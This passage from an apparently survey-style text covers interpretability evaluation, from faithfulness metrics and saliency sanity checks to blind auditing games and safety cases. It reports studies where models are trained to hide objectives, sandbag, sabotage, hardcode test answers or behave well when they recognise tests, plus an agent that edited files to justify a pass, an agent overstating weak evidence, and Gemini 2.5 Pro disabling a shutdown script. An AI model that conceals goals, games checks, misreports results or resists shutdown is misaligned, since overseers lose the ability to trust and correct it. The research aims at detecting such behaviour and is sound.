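Models can also explain their own answers in words, and researchers have proposed several metrics for how faithful these explanations are. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) introduced Causal Diagnosticity to compare these metrics. It improves on the test by Chan and colleagues, which assumed that explanations from existing methods were more faithful than random scores.

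Zaman and Srivastava edit one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but "she is a researcher" is a faithful explanation only for the first. A good metric should score that explanation above "she is a lawyer" for the first model. The table shows how often each metric did so for Qwen and then Gemma, with ties counting as half. Random scoring would get 0.5.

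| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Early Answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

Filler Tokens replaces the explanation with dots and measures how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. Early Answering keeps only the first third of the explanation. CC-SHAP checks whether the same input words matter for the answer and the explanation. Simulatability measures whether the explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer. Filler Tokens did best overall. Metrics that measured how much confidence changed generally did better than versions that only recorded whether the answer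 changed.

The test depends on the edits working. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured how often an edited model assigned a higher probability to its supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies, so CC-SHAP's score of 0.94 on analogies is hard to interpret.

Filler Tokens may also have succeeded because of how the main experiments made their edits. Each "edit" was a new fact stated in the prompt, and the faithful explanation repeated it. The metric replaces explanations with dots, so two of equal length become identical, and it favours whichever one made the model more confident before the replacement. That would probably be the one that agreed with the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava also tried editing the model's weights, which avoids this problem, and average scores on Qwen were similar for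 most metrics. But the weight edits were much less reliable on fact-checking, the task where the prompt edits had worked best.

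## Random controls and agreement between methods

Unlike most tests in the earlier sections, a null control measures how well a method scores when there is nothing to find, for example on a network with random weights. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs get respectable interpretability scores on such networks. The best-known null control is older and tests attribution methods for images.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

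An edge detector marks sharp transitions in an image and uses no model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that its output can look strikingly like an attribution map. Someone who sees the outline of a bird may take it as the reason a classifier answered "bird", even if the picture contains no information about the classifier. They proposed two tests:

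1. Replace the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and compare the map after each step with the original map.
2. Shuffle the training labels, train a new model until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compare its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

If a map hardly changes when the model is retrained on random labels, it can't be explaining what the model learned from the real ones. For example, if the map for a CT scan stays the same after researchers assign the diagnoses at random and retrain the model, it doesn't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

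Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using four measures: the rank correlation of the pixel scores with their signs, the same correlation without signs, a measure of edge directions, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the tests. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, also failed.

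Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored. When signs were included, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The method multiplies a sensitivity by the input's distance from the baseline, so if the baseline is black, every black pixel scores zero regardless of the model. A map of a white digit on a black background therefore keeps the digit's shape even if the weights are random.

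### Biases in the randomisation test

The choice of task can make a good method fail. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so faithful maps of a random network and a trained one could both reasonably highlight it. They built tasks where the two maps ought to differ. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained model and both photographs for an untrained one.

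So guided backpropagation responds to the model, at least on some tasks. The evidence is mostly example maps. Adebayo and colleagues warned about this kind of visual check, but here the correct region was known. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful explanation must depend on the model, but they worry that a carefully run test may be too weak to separate methods, since both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient pass it.

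The similarity measure has a bias in the other direction. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that random noise gets an excellent score. For two patches with the same average value, SSIM reduces to

(2c + C) / (v1 + v2 + C)

where v1 and v2 are the variances of the patches, c is their covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. If the maps are unrelated noise, c is 0 and SSIM is about 0.005, which looks like great sensitivity to the model. If a method's maps keep some structure and c is 0.5, SSIM is about 0.50. Plain gradients are noisy in large networks, so they may owe part of their good score to noise.

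The order of randomisation also matters. When only the top layers are randomised, the lower layers work as before. If they filter out a patch of grass, it can't affect the output, and a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer in such a network, its scores for the 1,000 possible classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful explanation shouldn't change completely either.

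Binder and colleagues also report that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients on an occlusion test with blurred patches, although guided backpropagation does worse on randomisation. This comparison is weaker evidence than their argument about noise, which is mathematical and doesn't depend on it. Several of the researchers had helped to invent LRP and the kind of occlusion test they used, and they concede that occlusion creates implausible images. They conclude that the randomisation test can show whether an explanation responds to the model at all, but that nobody should use its scores to rank methods that pass.

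Two of the same researchers later helped to repair the test. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, averaged each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the noise. Gradient-based methods then did worse, and the largest gap between methods shrank slightly, from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Their second version randomises the whole network and measures how much the entropy of the map's values rises:

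score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

An edge detector would score zero, as it should. But entropy doesn't depend on where the values are in the map. If randomisation moved every highlighted pixel without changing the mix of values, the score would also be zero, even though the map had changed completely. The repaired test therefore works only if explanations of random models are more disordered, not merely different.

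### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and so found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem and needs a similar remedy.

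The proposal is to treat an explanation as an estimate. Researchers first state which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how they will measure its errors. For a circuit, the question might be what the model outputs when they replace everything outside the circuit. The permitted forms are subsets of components, and the error is the difference between that output and the intact model's output. The best explanation has the lowest average error. Since researchers estimate that error from a limited number of prompts, they should report its uncertainty and test the result against a stated alternative.

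Suppose the claim is that a certain layer of the language model BERT represents whether a film review is positive. The evidence is a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. The test would run as follows:

1. Choose a score, such as the probe's accuracy on reviews it has not seen.
2. Choose a null. Here it is the same architecture with random weights, which cannot have learned anything about sentiment.
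3. Create 100 such networks and repeat the whole procedure on each, including training the probe.
4. Count the random networks that score at least as well as the real one, and compute p = (1 + count) / (1 + 100).
5. Report p together with the size of the gap, its uncertainty and the choice of null.

If three of 100 random networks match the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none does, p is 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest value possible with 100 random networks. Twenty are enough to get below 0.05 if none matches, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

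*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran this test on 1,000 film-review sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. BERT may still represent sentiment, and its advantage over the random networks did grow in the later layers. But a probe can probably detect words like "great" even in a random network, for the same reason that an SAE can. Comparing the probe with random guessing therefore credits the model with information that was already in the text.

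### How the null can share the assumption

A different experiment in the same paper tested whether a small language model represents where places are. The null kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them, so the comparison tested whether those layers contribute anything. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. A probe after the random layers explained about 38%, and the final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested only whether training contributed anything. That null would presumably have scored much lower, and a layer that merely passed the embeddings along would have seemed to add knowledge of geography.

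A badly chosen null can also leave a shared assumption untested. Suppose researchers find a circuit by setting other components to zero, and score it in the same way. As a null, they score 100 random sets of components of the same size. The circuit will probably beat all of them, giving a p-value of about 0.01, because the search selected it for doing well under this treatment. The result rules out luck, but it doesn't test whether zeros distort the model, since zeros affect the circuit and the null alike. The comparison is also unfair, because only the circuit was chosen by a search. Repeating the search on each null model, as step 3 requires, would make the comparison fair but still wouldn't test for distortion.

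Even a perfect null can't distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Either component alone reproduces the output when the other is set to zero, so a circuit containing only A or only B is perfectly faithful, though neither is the whole mechanism. Another intervention can distinguish the two circuits. If researchers set A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. When nobody knows which intervention would distinguish the explanations, the paper recommends reporting every one that fits. This seems right, but the list may be very long for a large model.

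The proposal requires researchers to disclose their choice of questions, forms and nulls so that readers can object, but it doesn't stop them from choosing ones that favour a preferred explanation. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

Some recent methods build null controls into their procedure. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), a method for reading a model's neurons, must pass two null controls before researchers may interpret anything. Its seven other checks describe how far the reading depends on factors such as the number and length of the prompts. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) applies a related idea to AI agents that analyse data and rate their support for a hypothesis on a scale with a midpoint of 50. The first check is whether the average rating on the real data exceeds 50, and the second is whether it differs from the average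 rating on noise. An agent that gave 70 to both would pass only the first check, while one that gave 40 to the data and 20 to noise would pass only the second, because its ratings differ but do not support the hypothesis.

### When agreement is evidence

If two methods give the same explanation, they may both be right, or they may share a fault. Psychologists face the same problem with personality tests. Two questionnaires on shyness may agree because both measure shyness, or because some people say yes to every question. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod design to tell these cases apart. Researchers measure at least two properties, each with at least two methods, and compare all the correlations. Scores for the same property should agree across methods, and more closely than scores for different properties do, even when a single method produced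 the latter.

In a hypothetical study, 60 image classifiers may rely on a hospital tag, the background, or both. Researchers measure each kind of reliance both by occlusion with grey patches and by taking new photographs with the tag or background changed and counting how often the classifier's answer changes. The table gives invented correlations across the 60 models.

| | Tag, occlusion | Background, occlusion | Tag, photographs |
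|---|---|---|---|
| Background, occlusion | 0.70 | | |
| Tag, photographs | 0.40 | 0.10 | |
| Background, photographs | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The two methods agree moderately about the tag (0.40) and the background (0.35), and much less when they measure different things (0.10), so occlusion does detect some real reliance. But its tag and background scores correlate at 0.70 with each other, although the photographs suggest that the two kinds of reliance are almost unrelated. A likely reason is that grey patches disrupt some classifiers more than others, wherever the patches are, and this may account for most of the variation in the occlusion scores.

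Suppose the researchers had used SHAP with the same grey patches instead of new photographs, and found a correlation of 0.85 between the two methods' scores for the tag. If occlusion's score for the tag also correlated at 0.65 with SHAP's score for the background, most of the agreement could come from the patches. The correlation of 0.40 with the photographs would be better evidence, despite being lower, because grey patches can't have caused it. The researchers could not have detected this problem without scoring a second property, in this case the background.

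Dissimilar methods may measure different things, as occlusion and Shapley values do in the three-word model. Disagreement between them is therefore a reason to find out what each measures before rejecting either.

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they came across disagreements between attribution methods in their daily work. The interviews don't establish how large these disagreements are or how often they would change a decision. Disagreement would matter for Fontanesi and colleagues' graph network, where CAM and integrated gradients pointed to different rules. Faithfulness metrics can't always settle such cases, because they also disagree with each other.

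Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree on it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds this agreement to the training objective, which lets developers control how much the methods disagree. The resulting model may be easier to explain, but the methods' agreement on it is no longer independent evidence that they are right, for the same reason that a high comprehensiveness score means little after somebody has optimised for it.

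### Rerunning the research

Replication by other people is the usual protection against mistakes and wishful analysis, but it takes time. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that checks interpretability research by running its code. The agents check whether the conclusions match the recorded results, try to reproduce those results without seeing the report, and test whether the findings hold for a new model or new data.

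Bai and colleagues applied it to 30 projects. More than 90% failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence. These figures are weak evidence about published research, because AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects. The standard was also strict, since a single failure in any of three runs counted and one of the reproducibility checks was for duplicated code.

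An AI agent asked to replicate the indirect-object circuit reported that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the logit difference and so gave the wrong name the higher logit on average. In another project, removing the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components, so the null control contradicted the claim. A third project calculated a correlation of 0.66 from only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the correlation on the full dataset was 0.72. One of the human-written projects lacked the code for two of its reported analyses.

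The system found 67 of the 87 problems that human judges identified, and 51 that they had missed. Its agreement with the judges was above 80%, but fell to about 45% on average when it could not run the code. The judges were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one judge, so a more independent panel might have disagreed more. In early runs, the system sometimes edited the original files to justify a pass, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access to them.

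Rerunning code can expose missing files, selective reporting and conclusions that contradict the results, but it can't show that a metric measures the right thing. If a circuit scores well because setting activations to zero distorts the model, rerunning the code will reproduce the good score. Testing on new data helps with other problems but can miss this one, since Makelov and colleagues' illusory direction also worked on new sentences. Campbell and Fiske used "reliability" for agreement between very similar measurements and "validity" for agreement between very different ones, so an exact rerun establishes only reliability. To test validity, a second team would have to examine the same claim with an intervention that was not used to find or score the original explanation.

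## Blind audits and practical tasks as outside tests

In an auditing game, the organisers train a hidden behaviour into a language model, and other people or AI agents try to find it. Unlike a second team re-examining a claim, these investigators don't know what they are looking for. The organisers know what they planted, so they can mark the answers without any interpretability metric.

### The first game and its replay

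In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue the objective of pleasing reward models and to conceal it. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active SAE features, but describes SAEs as only one of several techniques in the game. We therefore can't tell from three wins out of four how much the SAEs added. The same people can't play again without SAEs to find out, because they now know the answer.

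AI agents can replay a game as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an agent that can question the model, search the model's training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. A single agent won Marks and colleagues' game 13% of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning.

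This is good evidence that interpretability helped in this game, but Anthropic also used the game to develop the agents and acknowledges that the results may therefore be unrepresentative, despite its precautions against overfitting. The data search may also have been unusually powerful because the flaw was planted using synthetic documents, which would not exist for an accidental flaw. In the audits of the misaligned Haiku model, where agents had no training data to search, most attempts failed even with a natural language autoencoder.

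### AuditBench

One hidden objective is a small sample, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained some models on example conversations and others on invented documents describing the behaviour.
2. They trained each model not to admit the behaviour. The milder training rewarded evasive answers, and the stricter training also penalised confessions.
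3. They gave an AI agent ordinary chat access, usually with one additional tool, and ran it 16 times on each model.
4. The agent made ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour.

The second step was necessary because models trained on documents initially confessed on about 51% of test prompts (Sheshadri et al.). The stricter training reduced that rate to about 2%.

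| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Without the helper model, they did no better than ordinary chat, so most of the gain came from asking more varied questions.

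The five tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder concealment training, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stricter training. A developer who had tested the tools only on models with the milder training would have expected them to help on the others too.

The most favourable case for SAEs was a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Ordinary chat exposed this in 1 of 16 runs, and adding SAEs raised that to 8. Activation oracles exposed it in 14, and two of the tools with a helper model did so in 15 each. However, this model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had set aside for developing the tools, so the result is weaker evidence than the same result on a model they had not used.

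### A tool can find the evidence without helping the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool without an agent, by asking a language model whether the tool's output contained information that would identify the planted behaviour. Tools that scored well often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

They give three reasons for it. Agents neglected useful tools, and never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Noisy tools also distracted them. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, which sent agents after false leads. Finally, agents sometimes saw the right evidence without understanding it. For example, one model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test answers. The SAE showed features about the input and output formats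 of competitive programming problems, but agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding.

The third reason points to a problem with scoring tools in isolation. A judge who knows that the model hardcodes answers can easily see why a feature about programming formats matters, but an investigator who doesn't know this has to pick the feature out of a long list and guess what it means. Many demonstrations of interpretability have the same weakness, because the researcher already knows which behaviour the features are supposed to explain.

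The gap also depends on the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and expect that more capable agents may need less help. A low success rate could therefore reflect a poor tool or an investigator that uses it poorly, and we can't tell which from the game alone.

### Including innocent models

Investigators who know that a model has a hidden behaviour have no reason to report that they found nothing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), investigators had to identify which of five models were sandbagging, or concealing their abilities during tests. The others had only harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, and flagging one of them counted as an error.

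At first, the investigators classified only one of the five models correctly and flagged all three innocent ones. When they could also train the models, they got two right. Deception probes correctly pointed to one sandbagging model but also reacted to the harmless oddities. In an auditing game without innocent models, those probes could have counted as a success. The innocent models serve as a null control, though five models are far too few to estimate an error rate.

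Auditors may not need interpretability in easier cases. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without training them to hide it. A researcher with an automated auditing agent distinguished these from two benign models within two hours, using only the models' behaviour. The agent's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded incriminating examples for the other two, but these were lost among thousands of transcripts.

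### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Training a model on a narrow set of examples can leave traces that make the planted behaviour unusually easy to read. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this as follows:

1. Run the original model and the altered one on the same 10,000 web texts, which have nothing to do with the planted behaviour.
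2. Subtract the original model's activations from the altered model's at each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words), and average the differences.
3. Add an average difference to the altered model's activations while it answers an unrelated request.

When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained on false facts about baking cakes began writing about a cake-baking method. Agents that could see such results were more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as agents that could only ask questions, and over 30 times better at identifying the specific details. The training seems to have shifted the activations towards its subject even where the subject was irrelevant. An auditor can win an auditing game with a tool that detects this shift, even if the tool doesn't explain how the behaviour works.

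Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces. Szablewski and colleagues got less consistent results when they used activation oracles to compare eight pairs of models trained with and without unrelated data. Mixing made the behaviour substantially harder to detect in two pairs, easier in two, and had little effect in four.

Their main experiment shows how much the method used to plant a habit can matter. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless habits, such as preferring Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They then trained other models to imitate these models' responses. Activation oracles revealed the habit in 41.1% of tests on the original models but only 16.3% of tests on the imitators. The figure was 5.6% for imitators of models that had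 learned their habit from pairs of better and worse answers. So two models can behave alike on the relevant prompts and still differ greatly in how easy they are to audit. These models had only about a billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to large ones.

Planting a behaviour doesn't always make it easier to detect. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to underperform may be harder to catch than one that develops the behaviour by accident, because it doesn't need to write out any reasoning about underperforming. Planted models could therefore be unrealistically easy or unrealistically hard to catch.

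In the best available comparison with natural behaviours, Karvonen and colleagues found that three tools for reading activations (activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs) did not help predict how prompt edits would change a model's behaviour, although all three had helped in auditing games. They suggest that a planted behaviour often appears in the activations as something that doesn't belong there. If a model has been trained to keep a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for a concept that is active but absent from the conversation. But when a model misreads a function because of its parameter names, nothing looks out of place because the names are in the prompt, and the auditor has to discover that they caused the error.

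### Practical tasks and simple baselines

Researchers can also avoid planting anything by testing whether a method is useful. The standard comparison for SAEs is with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activations x by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w·x + c

An SAE probe does the same with the activities of the latents, z:

score = v·z + c

The SAE computes z from x, so z can't contain information that x lacks. An SAE probe can outperform a probe on x only if z makes that information easier to use. If one latent responded only to harmful intent, a probe could rely on that latent instead of accidental features of the training prompts, and should then be more accurate on unfamiliar prompts.

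In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which performed very well and needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of tests. SAE probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. SAEs also looked promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but the researchers then got similar results with simple methods. Without those comparisons, these experiments would have counted as successes for SAEs. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the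 researchers add that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on such tasks.

These results remove one common argument for SAEs, that their latents must be real because they are useful. They don't show that the latents are false, because a latent could correspond exactly to something the model uses and still be a worse detector than a probe trained for the purpose.

### The pragmatic position

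In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made practical tasks the centre of its interpretability team's strategy. The team had spent much of 2024 trying to improve how well SAEs reconstruct activations with few latents. In hindsight, the team thought practical tasks would have taught it more and faster, since nobody knew what a slightly lower reconstruction error implied. It now recommends choosing a task that tracks a real safety goal, trying the simplest methods first, and developing complicated ones only if the simple ones fail.

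Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers derived a direction for recognising tests from the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. SAEs did not outperform this simple method.

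Sometimes reading a model's written reasoning and changing its prompt is enough to investigate a behavior. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script in an experiment, the DeepMind team read its reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied.

The team still values SAEs for discovering things nobody thought to look for, which is how they helped in Marks and colleagues' game. A linear probe can't do this, because someone has to choose the property and label examples of it. Comparisons with probes therefore test SAEs on a task where they have little advantage.

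### Useful for the wrong reason

Success on a task doesn't show that an explanation is true. In AuditBench, agents that could use text completion, with varied prompts from a helper model, found the planted behaviour in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models. They probably succeeded because those models reproduced text like their training documents. This helps an auditor but doesn't explain how the behaviour arises in the network.

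An interpretability tool could also help by accident, since a list of features may lead an agent to ask about subjects it would otherwise have ignored, even if the list reveals little about the model. One could test for this by giving some agents features from an unrelated model as a placebo. If they won just as often as agents given the real features, the benefit would come from the variety of the suggestions. Szablewski and colleagues use a related control when they grade tools' results on a model trained for one habit as if it had been trained for another.

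The steering result has a similar weakness. The rise to 8% could mean that the model behaves worse when it doesn't recognise a test, or that the subtraction disrupted it in some other way. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. It also reports that several directions completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't lead it to blackmail. These directions would all count as successes if judged by whether the model stopped mentioning tests, although they had different effects on its behaviour.

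*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability has to compete with methods that don't use the model's internals, the research that survives will be whatever improves the score, whether or not it produces understanding. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objects that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small, practical improvements.

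The first criticism seems stronger against classification tasks than against the approach as a whole, because some tasks can test understanding. For example, Google DeepMind suggests using an explanation to find a small change to a prompt that alters the model's behaviour in a predicted way. An explanation that leads to many surprising, correct predictions of this kind is more likely to be true than one that only improves a classifier.

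The worry that current tasks will miss future failures is harder to answer. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a benchmark of such cases but fail on a model that deceives strategically without writing anything down. Karvonen and colleagues point out that interpretability is most valuable where no other method can check the answer, but any benchmark needs cases that another method can check.

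### Which forms of circularity remain

The table compares blind audits, practical classification tasks and Karvonen and colleagues' prompt edits on the four forms of circularity.

| Does the design avoid it? | Blind audit | Practical classification task | Predicting prompt edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The metric is the method's own objective | Yes | Yes, unless researchers trained the method for that task | Yes |
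| Method and test interfere with the model in the same way | Yes | Yes | Yes, since the test changes only the prompt |
| The test data suit the method's assumptions | Only if planting leaves no unusual traces | Mostly, if the data are natural | Mostly, though only for causes that an edit can isolate |
| The same data serve to find and confirm | Only if nobody tuned the tools on the same models | Yes, with new data | Yes, with new behaviours |

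Steering tasks differ from classification on the second row, because the intervention that is supposed to reveal the behaviour may also produce it.

In blind audits, the fourth problem is easier to fix than the third, because organisers can keep some models secret until the tools are final. For the third, they can't prove that a planted behaviour resembles a natural one, but they can plant it in several ways and check whether a tool's success depends on the method. Szablewski and colleagues recommend this, and suggest including models that learned the behaviour by imitation, which take few resources to make and were among the hardest to interpret.

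## What a safety case should require of interpretability evidence

Blind audits measure how often a tool finds behaviours that somebody planted. A developer who cites such results in a safety case has to connect them to a claim about a different model, which may have no hidden behaviour.

### From a claim down to its evidence

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. Developers split each broad claim into narrower ones until they reach claims they can test. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that industries such as aerospace and nuclear power used safety cases long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risks, so developers don't have to prove that it is harmless.

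*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers first decide what counts as part of the system and under what conditions it will operate. For a coding agent, the system might include its sandbox (the closed environment it runs in), while the rest of the internet might count as its surroundings. Engineers usually focus on harm from intended use rather than from attacks. This approach is poorly suited to hidden objectives, because a model that has one may be working against the people assessing it.

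Some safety cases don't need interpretability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument from inability, in which a model is safe enough because it isn't good enough at hacking to cause serious harm. Once the model is good enough, that argument fails, and the developer may need a claim about what the model is trying to do.

Suppose a developer wants to use a capable coding agent and has audited it with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which translates activations into text. The safety case might run as follows:

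1. The agent is safe enough for this use, partly because it has no hidden harmful objective.
2. It has no such objective, because the audit looked for one and found nothing.
3. Finding nothing is informative, because the NLA would have shown such an objective.

The third claim carries most of the weight, and it depends on four narrower ones.

| Narrower claim | Circular or weak support | Test that could count against it |
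|---|---|---|
| The objective would affect the activations the NLA reads | The NLA explains much of their variance | Plant objectives in several ways and see whether they show up at the chosen layer |
| The NLA would put the objective into words | The reconstructor trained with it can use its text | Have outsiders judge whether the text names the planted objective |
| The auditor would notice those words | Someone who knows the objective can find it in the text | Use auditors who don't know the objective |
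| The tool works on this model as it did on the test models | Its reconstruction score is equally high on this model | Plant objectives in copies of this model |

A circular metric could leave the second row of the chain unsupported. If the developer's only evidence there is that the NLA explains 70% of the variance, the developer is citing the NLA's own training objective. The NLA for a small Qwen model scored almost as high after training on deliberately false summaries. Without support for the second row, a clean audit is weak evidence about hidden objectives, however carefully the auditors worked.

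Small doubts about the four claims also add up. If each claim has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.9^4, or about 66%. A blind audit helps because it tests the first three together, so nobody has to estimate their probabilities separately, but the fourth still needs its own evidence.

### What developers say now

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

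Bu Shuqing gives the details in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The documentation covers how the developer trains the model to behave well, contains it, and monitors it. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and if a new problem could invalidate the argument, the developer starts a plan for pausing the affected training. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice.

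Bu's list of requirements includes monitors with high recall for known types of misbehaviour, meaning that they catch nearly every case. It doesn't include interpretability. The monitoring requirement doesn't cover a hidden objective of an unknown type, and even for known types, measured recall depends on which cases the developer tests.

Anthropic already uses interpretability in its safety work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and checked the findings with other methods. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that tools for translating activations into text support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks fully and towards work that could improve safety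 within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier.

Anthropic made this change partly because reading a model's written reasoning may be becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers may therefore rely more on tools that read activations, whether or not those tools have become more reliable.

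No regulator has set a standard for how good interpretability tools must be. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute says it wants to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards, but does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

### Amodei's hopes and Nanda's doubts

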